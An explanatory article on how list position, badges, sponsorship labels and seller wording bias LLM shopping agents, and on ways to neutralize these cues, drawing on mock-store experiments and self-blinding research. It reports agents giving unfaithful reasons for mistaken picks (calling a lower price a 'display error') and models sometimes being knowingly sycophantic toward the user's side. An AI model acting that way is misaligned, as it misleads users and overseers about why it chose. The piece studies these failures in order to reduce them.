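# Neutralizing presentation cues before an AI agent compares products

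## Presentation cues and four ways to neutralize them

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a large language model to find, compare and sometimes buy products for a person. The person types a request, and the agent reads product listings and returns a product, usually with a few sentences explaining the pick. Listings contain facts such as price and capacity, but they also come with presentation cues, which are features of how a store shows a product that can influence a choice without changing the product or its price. These cues include the product's position in the list, platform badges such as "Overall Pick", sponsorship labels that mark paid placements, and promotional sentences added by the seller. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed in a mock store that position, badges and sponsorship labels all affect which products agents pick.

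Neutralizing a cue means stopping it from affecting the agent's choice. A developer can average results over shuffled product orders, hide labels and badges, rewrite listings as plain attributes, or instruct the model to disregard the cue. The methods differ in how much work they take and how much useful information they remove with the cue.

### From a request to a pick

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) splits product advice into stages. The agent identifies the request's hard constraints, which a product must meet, and its soft preferences, which the agent may trade off against each other. It also needs a pool of candidates, from which it drops those that break a constraint before ranking the rest and picking one. The paper lists 19 ways this process can go wrong. An agent that records "SUV or minivan" as "SUV only" needs a different fix from one that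 correctly notes the need for six seats but then chooses a five-seat car.

Retrieval, the step that gathers the candidate products, often happens outside the model. In *MACS* (2026), a design for a conversational shopping system, the shopping agent turns the user's message into typed fields such as budget, excluded brands and required specifications, and a separate merchant agent searches the catalogue and enforces the hard constraints. The results come back as listings, either on a web page, which the model may read from a screenshot, or through a data feed, a structured list of products in a format such as JSON. A data feed removes the page layout, but its entries still come in some order and may contain the seller's text.

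The model then compares the listings, picks one and gives a reason for its choice. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation agents, uses an output format with a product ID and a text field for why the product fits. Allouah and colleagues prompt the model to give its reasoning before the purchase. In both designs, the model that picks the product also writes the reason, and Hallak and colleagues do not treat such text as a trace of the model's internal computation.

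Take a person who asks for a reliable 1.7-litre electric kettle for at most $45. Retrieval returns three, all of the right size.

| | Price | Rating | Place in list | Badge or label | Promotional sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | $40 | 4.3 | 1 | "Sponsored" | none |
| Kettle B | $37 | 4.5 | 2 | "Overall Pick" | none |
| Kettle C | $35 | 4.5 | 3 | none | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." |

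On listed price and rating alone, Kettle C is the best choice, because it is the cheapest and no kettle has a higher rating. But the store's return records, which the listings mostly leave out, show that buyers send back 10% of Kettles A and C and only 2% of Kettle B. If this person would pay $50 to avoid the trouble of a return, the expected cost of each kettle is its price plus $50 times its return rate. That comes to $45 for A, $38 for B and $40 for C, so B is the best buy by $2.

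In permutation averaging, the developer runs the comparison with the kettles in several orders and combines the picks, for instance by majority vote. Three kettles have six possible orders, so using them all takes six model calls instead of one. In hiding, software deletes "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" from the listings before the model reads them. Normalization also happens before the model reads the listings, but it replaces their free text with a fixed set of attributes in common units, which a person or another model must extract correctly. A debiasing prompt leaves the listings unchanged and instructs the model to disregard the cue or follow a procedure that limits its effect. This method takes the least work of the four, but it depends entirely on the model following the instruction.

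None of these methods affects retrieval. If the store's search never returned a better Kettle D, shuffling A, B and C will not add it. The methods also don't edit the stated reason, which can change only because the model has read something different or received different instructions.

Commercial systems already rewrite some product text. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT may simplify the titles and descriptions it receives from third parties, since merchants describe the same product in different ways. It also generates labels such as "Budget-friendly" and "Most popular", which OpenAI does not guarantee or verify. "Budget-friendly" might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. A developer who removes a store's badges can therefore introduce new ones if the rewriting step generates labels like these.

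### What the buyer loses with the cue

Whether removing a cue costs the buyer anything depends on what the cue adds to the facts already in the listing. Write *x* for those facts, *c* for the cue and *u* for how well the product suits the user. Removal costs nothing if

E[*u* | *x*, *c*] = E[*u* | *x*],

that is, if someone who has read the price, rating and specifications would not revise their estimate of the product on learning about the cue. If they would revise it, an agent that weighed the cue correctly would on average do at least as well with it as without it, and sometimes better.

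List order usually comes close to meeting the condition, and a random or alphabetical order meets it exactly. A store's default ranking is less arbitrary. *The Power of Rankings*, a study of how order affects online shoppers, notes that platforms put the most relevant products at the top. Amazon's 2023 policy text, reproduced by the trade outlet ChannelX, lists the main factors in its default order as customer actions, such as how often people buy an item, and details such as title and price. Position can therefore carry some information about popularity, although the number of ratings in the listing may carry much of the same information. Advertising makes position harder to interpret. For *Sponsored is the New Organic*, Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in four countries and found at least one sponsored result above the top organic (unpaid) one in 85%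 of cases. Clicks on those advertisements can in turn affect the organic ranking.

Badges and sponsorship labels are harder to dismiss. "Amazon's Choice" marks products that are highly rated, well priced and ready to ship, according to *Badges of Honor*, a guide by Manny_Amazon on the company's seller forum. On average, these products also arrive faster and are returned less often than the alternatives, and sellers cannot pay for the badge. An agent can already read the price and rating in the listing, but the listing may not show return rates or delivery records. If the kettle store awards "Overall Pick" on similar grounds, the badge on Kettle B is the agent's only indication of B's low return rate (2%).

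That is the platform's own description of its badge, and independent evidence is less favorable. Bansal, Banerjee and Chakraborty (2023), in *These Deals Won't Last!*, recorded badges on 12 shopping sites in India over 45 days. They found no clear pattern in which products received badges, and products without them seemed to have higher ratings. Some scarcity or urgency badges stayed up for the whole period. A low-stock notice that never comes down is close to worthless as information, and the buyer loses nothing if it is hidden.

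A sponsorship label can also serve as a warning. Dash and colleagues found that the top sponsored results cost 50% more than the corresponding organic ones in more than half of the instances they examined, and that almost half of the sponsored results never appeared in the first three pages of organic results. An agent can see the higher price in the listing, but the label is its only hint of a poor organic rank. Paying for placement does not make a product bad, and the same product can appear on a page both as an advertisement and as an organic result.

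Promotional wording mixes facts with framing, sometimes within one sentence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) separates cues that carry information from cues that only restate it. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" makes a factual claim, whether or not it is true. The sentence on Kettle C, which comes from the paper's materials, reports the same return rate as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" but leaves a different impression, so the difference between the two is framing. Deleting the sentence removes the fact along with the impression. Normalization can keep the fact as "return rate: 10%". But if the feed has no figure for A and B, Kettle C becomes the only product with a visible defect, which puts its seller at a disadvantage for having disclosed it.

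Who controls each cue also matters. The platform sets the order and awards the badges, while the seller writes the promotional sentence and can attach it to any kettle, good or bad.

A cue that carries real information may still be worth removing if the agent overreacts to it. Buecheler and colleagues measure a cue's pull as a price-equivalent, the price premium at which an agent choosing between two matched products picks the one with the cue half the time. For the person buying the kettle, the badge on Kettle B indicates a return rate 8 percentage points lower, which is worth $4, so an agent that would pay $4 for the badge values it about right. An agent that would pay $10 for it would still buy Kettle B at $44, when B's expected cost is $45 and Kettle C is available at $40, so this user would be better off if that agent had never seen the badge.

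### Three questions for every method

For each method, we can ask whether the agent's pick stops depending on the cue, whether the user gets a better product, and whether the agent's stated reason reflects its actual reason more faithfully.

Dependence on the cue is the easiest of these to check. A tester keeps the kettles and their prices fixed, changes the cue, and runs the agent many times, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A position effect is a change in a product's chance of selection that comes only from its place in the list. If the agent picks Kettle A as often from the bottom of the list as from the top, there is no position effect. Passing this test doesn't show that the agent chooses well, since an agent that always bought the most expensive kettle would also pass.

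Judging whether the user got a better product requires a standard from outside the agent. Hallak and colleagues consider advice good if it satisfies the user's firm requirements, rests on accurate facts and makes a defensible trade-off among preferences, so several answers may be acceptable. The kettle example gives expected costs of $45, $38 and $40, which settle the ranking, but real tests seldom have such a clear standard.

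Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A shopping agent's stated reason is faithful when it names what led the agent to choose the product. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, an explanation can be correct and plausible but still unfaithful if the model reached the same answer through different reasoning. For example, "Kettle C has the lowest price" can be true even if the agent chose the kettle for another reason.

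The practical test is to change a factor and see whether the agent's choice changes. If moving a kettle down the list changes the choice, a stated reason that doesn't mention list position is incomplete. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same standard by asking a model to include every factor that could matter for predicting its answers to very similar questions. However, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of outputs alone show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because they don't examine the process inside the model. Other proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness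 as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how faithful an explanation is, so the question here is whether a reason becomes *more* faithful.

The three answers can easily differ in the kettle example. Suppose an agent picks Kettle C whenever C is first or second in the list, and otherwise picks whichever kettle is first. In the store's order, it picks Kettle A and explains that A offers good value and solid reviews. If we instead average its picks over all six orders, C gets four votes and A and B get one each, so C wins however the store arranges its page, and the user's expected cost falls from $45 to $40. The explanation attached to the winner comes from one of C's four runs: "lowest price, and no kettle has a higher rating". It doesn't mention that the agent would have rejected C in that run if C had been listed last. The explanation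 may fit the vote, which no longer depends on position, but only by luck, because averaging didn't make the agent's account of any single comparison more accurate.

Another agent picks Kettle B because of its badge but says it chose B for its rating and fair price. When the badge is hidden, the agent picks C and gives price and rating as its reasons, and changing either one would now change the pick. The choice no longer depends on the badge and the stated reason is more faithful, but the user ends up with a worse kettle, at an expected cost of $40 instead of $38.

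An instruction can fail on all three counts. The agent that favours early places may still pick Kettle A after being told to disregard list order, and say that it compared the products without regard to their position. The user still gets the worst of the three kettles, along with a false assurance about how the agent chose it.

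## A mock store with randomized positions and badges

Allouah and colleagues used their mock store, ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), to measure how strongly position, badges and sponsorship labels influence three shopping agents. They also tested one of the four neutralizing methods, telling the agents to ignore position. Their measurements allow a rough estimate of the effect of hiding labels, which they did not test. The figures below come from the October 13, 2025 version of the paper.

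### Eight products in a grid

The store shows eight products at a time, in two rows of four. It has eight categories (fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines), each stocked with eight real listings from Amazon. The agent searches the store, takes a screenshot of the results and calls a function that adds one product to the cart. It can't open a product page, so the screenshot is its only source of information about the listings.

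The researchers prompted each model to choose a product that would suit a typical person, describing the shopper as having no particular requirements. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All ran without a separate reasoning mode, which the researchers considered too slow for live shopping.

For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 scenarios per category, or 4,000 for each model. In every scenario, software shuffled the eight products and put "Sponsored" on between one and four of them. It put "Overall Pick" on one of the others and "Only X Remaining", a scarcity notice, on a product with neither label. It also varied the prices, ratings and review counts around their real values. For example, a product with a real rating of 4.5 could show anything from 4.1 to 4.9. About 95% of prices fell between 56% and 180% of the original.

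ACES assigned badges at random, so if agents pick a product more often when it has the badge, the badge is the cause. Random assignment also means that products with the badge were on average no better than products without it, whereas the badge on Kettle B indicated a low return rate. The experiment can therefore measure how much a badge influences an agent's choice, but it can't determine how much influence a badge should have.

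### From picks to coefficients

To separate the influences on each pick, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives each product a score:

*V* = position + labels + *b*₁ × ln(price) + *b*₂ × rating + *b*₃ × ln(number of reviews) + product constant

The position term adds one coefficient if the product is in the top row and another for its column, with the bottom row and the fourth column as the baseline. The label term adds a coefficient for each label the product carries. The product constant covers whatever makes one toothpaste more attractive than another in every scenario, such as its brand or picture.

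The agent's choice also has a random part. If that part follows a particular distribution (the Type I extreme value distribution), the chance that the agent picks product *j* out of eight is

P(*j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ) / [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*₈)].

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed picks most likely. For Claude, the coefficient for "Overall Pick" came out at 1.060. To see what that means, take a product that Claude would pick 10% of the time without the badge:

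- Its odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
- The badge multiplies the odds by exp(1.060) = 2.89, which gives 0.321.
- Converted back to a probability, that is 0.321 / 1.321 = 24.3%.

The model simplifies by using the same badge coefficient for staplers and washing machines. It also assumes that when one product becomes less attractive, the others gain in proportion to the shares they already had, though in reality the closest substitute might gain most.

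### How much position and badges mattered

If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each place in the grid would get 12.5% of the purchases. Under the fitted coefficients, Claude would instead buy from the second place in the top row 27% of the time and from the bottom left corner 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner 37% of the time, and Gemini would buy more often from the right half of the page. A store therefore can't correct for position with one fixed layout, because the best place for one model may be a poor one for another.

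| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases from the top row, if all products were identical | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| A 10% chance becomes, with "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| A 10% chance becomes, with "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price-equivalent of the top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Price-equivalent of "Overall Pick" | +92% | +65% | +138% |

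The scarcity notice had little effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 and made Gemini somewhat less likely to buy.

A cue's price-equivalent is the price increase that would bring the product's score back to where it was without the cue. For Claude and the badge, the price would rise to exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92 times the original, where 1.623 is the size of the price coefficient. If Claude treated kettles the same way, it would be as likely to buy a $37 kettle for $71 with the badge as for $37 without it, although the badge on Kettle B was worth only $4 to the buyer.

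The largest of these figures, 92% and 138%, are rough because few prices in the experiment rose by more than 80%, so the fitted curve extends beyond most of the data. But even if a badge offset only half of such a premium, it would still be worth far more to the agent than it was to the kettle buyer.

### Telling the model to ignore position

In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with two sentences added to the prompt. They told the model not to be influenced by a product's position, and to judge products only on their title or description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". In another version, they added that the user was price sensitive. They reran the original prompt at the same time, so that changes in the models since August would not distort the comparison.

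| Coefficient | Model | Original prompt | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position" and "price sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Claude | 1.250 | 1.039 | 0.602 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 1.076 | 0.977 | 0.616 |
| | Gemini | 0.659 | 0.420 | −0.206 |
| "Overall Pick" | Claude | 1.009 | 0.686 | −0.010 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.786 | 0.582 | 0.089 |
| | Gemini | 2.183 | 1.482 | 0.285 |
| Rating (per star) | Claude | 4.886 | 5.788 | 2.072 |
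| | GPT-4.1 | 7.862 | 9.047 | 4.345 |
| | Gemini | 5.739 | 5.965 | 1.453 |
| ln(price) | Claude | −1.740 | −1.762 | −5.644 |
| | GPT-4.1 | −1.586 | −1.750 | −9.243 |
| | Gemini | −1.957 | −2.035 | −6.612 |

The instruction to ignore position lowered the top-row coefficient slightly for all three models. With eight identical products, an agent that ignored rows would make 50% of its purchases from the top row. The instruction would reduce Claude's share from 78% to 74%, GPT-4.1's from 75% to 73%, and Gemini's from 66% to 60%.

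Allouah and colleagues describe the drop as statistically significant for Gemini but not for Claude or GPT-4.1, though their standard errors suggest that Claude's drop is significant too. The standard error of Claude's top-row coefficient was 0.046 under the original prompt and 0.045 under the new one. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.046² + 0.045²) = 0.064. The coefficient fell by 0.211, or 3.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand comparisons. The same calculation gives 4.1 standard errors for Gemini and 1.5 for GPT-4.1, whose drop could easily be noise.

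The instruction probably did reduce Claude's preference for the top row, but most of that preference remained, and Claude's preferences among columns hardly changed. Comparing coefficients from separate fits can also mislead because all of an agent's coefficients shrink together if its picks become more random overall. But Claude's weight on ratings went up while its top-row coefficient went down, so added randomness can't explain the drop.

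These coefficients can also change substantially within weeks. Under the same prompt, Gemini's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 in August to 0.659 in late September. Adding the instruction lowered it to 0.420, a smaller change than the earlier rise. A developer who measured the position effect in August and added the instruction in September could therefore have ended up with more position bias than before.

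The new prompt also weakened the badge's effect. If a product had a 10% chance of being picked without the "Overall Pick" badge, adding the badge raised that chance to 23% for Claude under the original prompt and 18% under the new one. For Gemini, it rose to 50% and 33%. The word "perhaps" may have led the models to give tags less weight, although the researchers didn't test the two sentences separately. Someone who trusts the store's badge wouldn't want this side effect from a prompt meant to deal with position.

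### Adding "the user is price sensitive"

The sentence about price sensitivity nearly eliminated the effect of badges, even though it doesn't mention them. The "Overall Pick" coefficient fell to about zero for Claude and GPT-4.1, and from 1.482 to 0.285 for Gemini. Position effects shrank too. If the products were identical, Claude and GPT-4.1 would still make about 65% of their purchases from the top row, while Gemini would now buy slightly more often from the bottom row.

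This happened because price came to dominate the decision, which reduced the influence of ratings as well as badges. Under the original prompt, Claude would accept a price about 32% higher for an extra 0.1 stars. With the price-sensitive prompt, it would accept one only about 4% higher. The figure fell from 64% to 5% for GPT-4.1 and from 34% to 2% for Gemini. Ratings are among the few indicators of quality in a listing, so the models became less susceptible to badges partly by giving less weight to quality in general.

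The sentence may be exactly right for a shopper who wants the cheapest acceptable product, and Allouah and colleagues describe it as a light form of personalization. For anyone else, it puts a false preference into the prompt. For example, it would steer the kettle buyer towards Kettle C, the cheapest, although Kettle B is the better buy. The researchers always added this sentence to the instruction to ignore position, so the results don't show what it would do alone.

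### The same products in a data feed

To test whether position and badges matter less without a web page, Allouah and colleagues gave the models the same randomized products as a JSON list without images. An example listing on their poster contains a title, a price, a rating and a number of reviews, followed by three fields that indicate whether the product is sponsored, is an overall pick or has a scarcity tag.

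Position still affected which product the models chose. If the products were identical, Claude would pick the first entry 30% of the time and the last one 4% of the time. GPT-4.1 would also pick the first entry most often, at 27%, while Gemini would most often pick the third. The Gemini result is less certain because the researchers tested that model on only 100 scenarios per category.

The effect of the badge grew for every model:

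| A product with a 10% chance becomes | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| with "Overall Pick", on the page | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| with "Overall Pick", in the feed | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| with "Sponsored", on the page | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| with "Sponsored", in the feed | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |

Part of this growth may come from picks being less random in the feed, since the coefficients for price and rating were mostly larger there too. Price-equivalents help to separate this effect from a stronger response to the badge, because they compare the badge with price under the same conditions. The badge's price-equivalent also rose in the feed, from 92% to 168% for Claude, from 65% to 178% for GPT-4.1 and from 138% to 253% for Gemini. Premiums that large again lie outside the range of prices in the experiment, but all three changed in the same direction.

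The experiment doesn't show what caused the change. The feed has no pictures, which leaves fewer things to compare, and it presents the badge as a separate field instead of a small mark in a screenshot. The model also explains its reasoning before it buys on the page, while in the feed it has to return a product number first and a brief reason last, with no other text. Any of these differences could have made the models rely more on an obvious signal.

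The instruction to ignore position worked little better in the feed than on the page. With identical products, GPT-4.1's share for the first entry would fall from 27% to 24%, while Claude's would rise from 30% to 35%. Allouah and colleagues report that position effects declined for Claude too, and its coefficient for the first entry did fall slightly, from 2.010 to 1.947. But the coefficients compare each entry with the last one, and those for the entries in between fell more, so the first entry's share would still rise. That increase may be noise, since the published standard errors aren't enough to test it, but there is no sign that the instruction made Claude less likely to choose the first entry.

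Although its instruction was about position, the same prompt weakened the badge's effect much more clearly than the position effect. Under the original prompt, "Overall Pick" would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 58% for Claude, 56% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for Gemini. With the position instruction, the same badge would raise it to 33%, 27% and 40%.

### What hiding the labels would probably do

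None of these experiments removed the labels, so the effect of removing them has to be inferred from the fitted model. In the feed, the sponsorship label cut a product's chance of being chosen by GPT-4.1 from 10% to 1.8%. Deleting the label from that one product should therefore restore the 10% chance, which would benefit the advertiser.

A developer would normally delete the label from every product, which makes the gain for each advertiser smaller. Suppose four of eight identical products are sponsored and the list order is random. GPT-4.1 would buy a sponsored product about 14% of the time with the labels visible and 50% of the time with them hidden. For Claude, the rate would rise from 34% to 50%. For Gemini, the label made no measurable difference in the feed, so hiding it should change little.

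Advertisers in real stores also pay for good positions. According to the coefficients for GPT-4.1 in the feed, a sponsored product at the top of the list has about half the odds of being chosen that an identical unsponsored product has at the bottom. Without the label, its odds would be almost three times those of the bottom product. A developer who hides sponsorship labels but keeps the store's order would give advertisers the full benefit of the position they paid for.

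This would be bad for users if the agent's penalty reflected something true about sponsored products. But GPT-4.1's penalty is unlikely to be the right size. A seller could offset the label with a 14% price cut on the page but would need a 53% cut in the feed. Paid placement means the same thing in both formats, so at least one of these penalties must be far off.

Hiding the "Overall Pick" badge would help the products that don't have it. If eight products in the feed were identical and one had the badge, Claude would pick that one 64% of the time, GPT-4.1 62% and Gemini 77%. Without the badge, its average share would fall to 12.5%. But the other seven products would not be chosen purely on their merits, because position would still affect the models' choices, including those the badge used to determine.

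The three kettles show what this could mean for a buyer. Assume that GPT-4.1's coefficients from the feed apply to them, that they differ only in price, rating, place and labels, and that the model gives no weight to the promotional sentence. The chances of a purchase would then be:

| | Labels visible | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle A (sponsored) | 0.3% | 9% |
| Kettle B ("Overall Pick") | 89% | 39% |
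| Kettle C | 11% | 53% |
| Buyer's average expected cost | $38.24 | $39.66 |

Hiding the labels costs this buyer $1.42 on average, mainly because the badge was the agent's only sign of Kettle B's low return rate. If all three kettles had a 10% return rate, the average cost would be $41.79 with the labels and $41.20 without them, so hiding them would save the buyer about 60 cents.

These estimates assume that the rest of the agent's behavior stays the same when the labels are removed. The experiment can't confirm that, because every scenario contained at least one sponsored product, one overall pick and one scarcity notice. Without labels, the models might rely more on ratings or position. The difficulty of removing labels also depends on the input format, since deleting a field from a feed is easier than erasing a badge from a screenshot.

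### What the agents said when they chose badly

Allouah and colleagues looked at the models' stated reasons in simpler tests, in which all eight products were identical except for price or rating. Since one product was clearly the best, any other choice was a mistake. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a different one 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes. When one product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it in 9.3% of trials.

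The researchers read the explanations that the models, including older ones, gave for their mistaken choices, and found three kinds. In some, the model treated all the products as identical. In others, it correctly identified the best product and then chose a different one without saying why. In the rest, it gave a reason for rejecting the best product, such as that the lower price was a "display error" or an outdated listing, or that it had chosen the "standard" price.

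The agents don't mention position in any of these explanations. In the simplest tests, the seven inferior products differed only in their position on the page, so an agent that passed over the best product had no other visible basis for choosing among the rest. The model may have picked at random in some cases, but if position influenced the choice, an explanation about display errors is unfaithful. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of explanation occurred, so these examples give reason to suspect unfaithful explanations but don't show how common they are.

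The prompt may encourage such explanations, because it asks the model what made its chosen product superior. In the feed, the reason comes after the product number, and the prompt allows no other text, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice unless the model reasoned privately beforehand.

The researchers did not check whether the instruction to ignore position changed the models' explanations. It could make them worse. Claude's share of purchases from the top row would fall only from 78% to 74%, so position would still affect its choices, but a model told to disregard position may be less likely to mention it.

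### Rewritten titles and newer models

Hiding labels leaves the seller's own text in place, and small changes to that text can also shift an agent's choices. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 acted as a seller's assistant and rewrote the title of one randomly chosen product in each category, using only the product's real features. The rewrites raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Only about a quarter of the rewrites had a clear effect, and the largest gain was 23.6 points.

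These figures all describe specific model versions. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from slightly favoring the bottom row to clearly favoring the top one. Its most frequent choice of toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, although the listings were the same. Allouah and colleagues' poster covers the newer Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and the general findings are the same. Position effects differ between models, sponsorship labels make a purchase less likely, and the platform's endorsement makes it more likely. A developer would still have to remeasure the size of each effect for the model in use.

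The store also simplifies one part of shopping by showing the agent all eight products at once. In a larger store, the agent has to decide which listings to open. Wadi and Ma studied this step in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, using 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models. The agents inspected more listings than human shoppers do, but they were less likely to inspect those further down and least likely to inspect those in the middle. An agent can therefore pass over a product because of its position, before comparing it with any others.

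## Hiding sponsorship labels and badges from the model

A label filter is software between the store and the model that removes sponsorship labels and badges from the listings and passes on the rest. Because the labels never reach the model, the filter doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to ignore them. The ACES agents kept most of their preference for the top row even when they were told to ignore position.

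### How a label filter works

The filter first has to find every copy of a label that could reach the model. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that agents that operate a browser collect screenshots, the page's HTML code and its accessibility tree (an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers). The word "Sponsored" can appear in each of these, so a filter that deletes it only from the code may leave it in the screenshot. One solution is to delete the label from the code, let the browser redraw the page, and then capture the screenshot and the tree. If the agent receives only a screenshot, the filter has to recognize the label in the image and paint over it, but a blank patch on one listing could still show that something was removed.

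The copies of labels and badges in the page code probably matter most. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), a study of how web agents handle online advertising, found that how well agents noticed and read an ad depended more on its machine-readable structure than on its visual appeal.

In a data feed, the sponsorship label is a separate field that ordinary code can delete. The code has to delete it from every entry, because if Kettle A loses its "sponsored: true" while B and C keep "sponsored: false", the missing field identifies A as the advertisement. Product numbers and links also need to be checked for signs of sponsorship, since a link that runs through an advertising server would identify the advertisement too.

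The software then gives the cleaned listings to the model in a new conversation and keeps its own record of what it removed:

| | The model reads | The software keeps aside |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | $40, 4.3 stars, first in the list | "Sponsored" |
| Kettle B | $37, 4.5 stars, second in the list | "Overall Pick" |
| Kettle C | $35, 4.5 stars, third in the list, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | nothing |

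Kettle C's promotional sentence stays, because it is part of the seller's text. When the model returns a product number, the software looks it up in the record. If the pick is Kettle A, the agent's interface can show the user that A was a paid placement, even though the model wasn't shown this. If the user asks for no sponsored products, the software can also use the record to drop Kettle A before the comparison.

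*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for advertising in general, in which information about an ad is sent with the content and the agent's interface shows the ad to the user. It acknowledges that companies running agents have little incentive to show publishers' ads that compete with their own revenue. A company that earns money from placements might be just as reluctant to disclose them.

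### Hiding a fact or asking the model to ignore it

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can disregard a fact it has read and answer as if it had never read it. They used GPT-4.1, which was also one of the ACES shopping agents, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model.

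Their first task had 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. The researchers filled in each description with every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts, and wrote a blinded version that mentioned neither. The versions were otherwise identical except for pronouns and grammar, so the difference between a model's answers to the full and blinded versions measures how much race and gender affected its answers.

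The researchers measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 would move an even chance of "yes" to 79% or 21%, depending on its direction, and a difference of 3.85 would move it to 98% or 2%.

| Average distance from the blinded answer | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
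| Asked what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Shown the full text, then told to consider only a redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Each of the three plain instructions moved both models' answers further from their blinded answers. The instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favored Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two. The answers could move further from the blinded ones while group differences shrank because the instructions also tended to make "yes" more likely in general, which doesn't favor any group.

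Some individual biases reversed. In the scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favored men by 0.67, but favored women by 1.95 when the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender. Qwen slightly favored women in the same decision, and the instruction not to discriminate turned this into a larger preference for men.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the model's decision changed. For example, raising the probability of "yes" from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 to the log-odds, but the answer is almost certainly "yes" either way. Adding any sentence to a prompt can also shift a model's answers, so part of the increase may come from the wording of the instructions.

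In the bottom row of the table, which matters most for designing a filter, race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones. A shopping agent that reads the original page before receiving a cleaned copy in the same conversation may therefore choose differently from one that reads only the cleaned copy.

The second task used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts and marked one of them as the user's. Switching which side belonged to the user moved Qwen's answer in the user's favor by an average of 16.1 in log-odds, and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 when it was told to ignore which side was the user's or to answer as if it didn't know. When told not to be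 sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favored the other side by 5.9.

### Consulting a copy that never saw the fact

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for prompting a fresh copy of the same model. Using this method, which they call self-blinding, a model could remove the biasing fact, ask the copy the question, and read the copy's answer before giving its own.

The models seldom used the tool well without help. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called the copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it. Under the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its calls, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of its calls. Sometimes a model sent the description without the question. In the disputes, Qwen hardly used the tool, while GPT-4.1 used it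 more but often gave the copy too little information.

The researchers therefore tested the effect of correct redaction by giving the models the copy's answer to a properly blinded prompt. In the decisions about people, both models nearly always followed the copy. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than under any other method, and no significant preference for a race or gender remained.

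In the disputes, some bias returned in the final answer. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. If the copy sided with the user in half of all cases, GPT-4.1 would side with the user in 53.5% of them (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.24). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the model giving the final answer still had information identifying the user's side, so the same bias could have acted again unintentionally.

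A label filter can avoid this problem by treating the blinded model's pick as final. Alternatively, a second model that can see the labels could overrule that pick. The second model might restore Kettle B because of an informative badge, or a worse kettle because of an uninformative one. Either way, the developer would have a record of both picks and could use it to check the agent's stated reasons.

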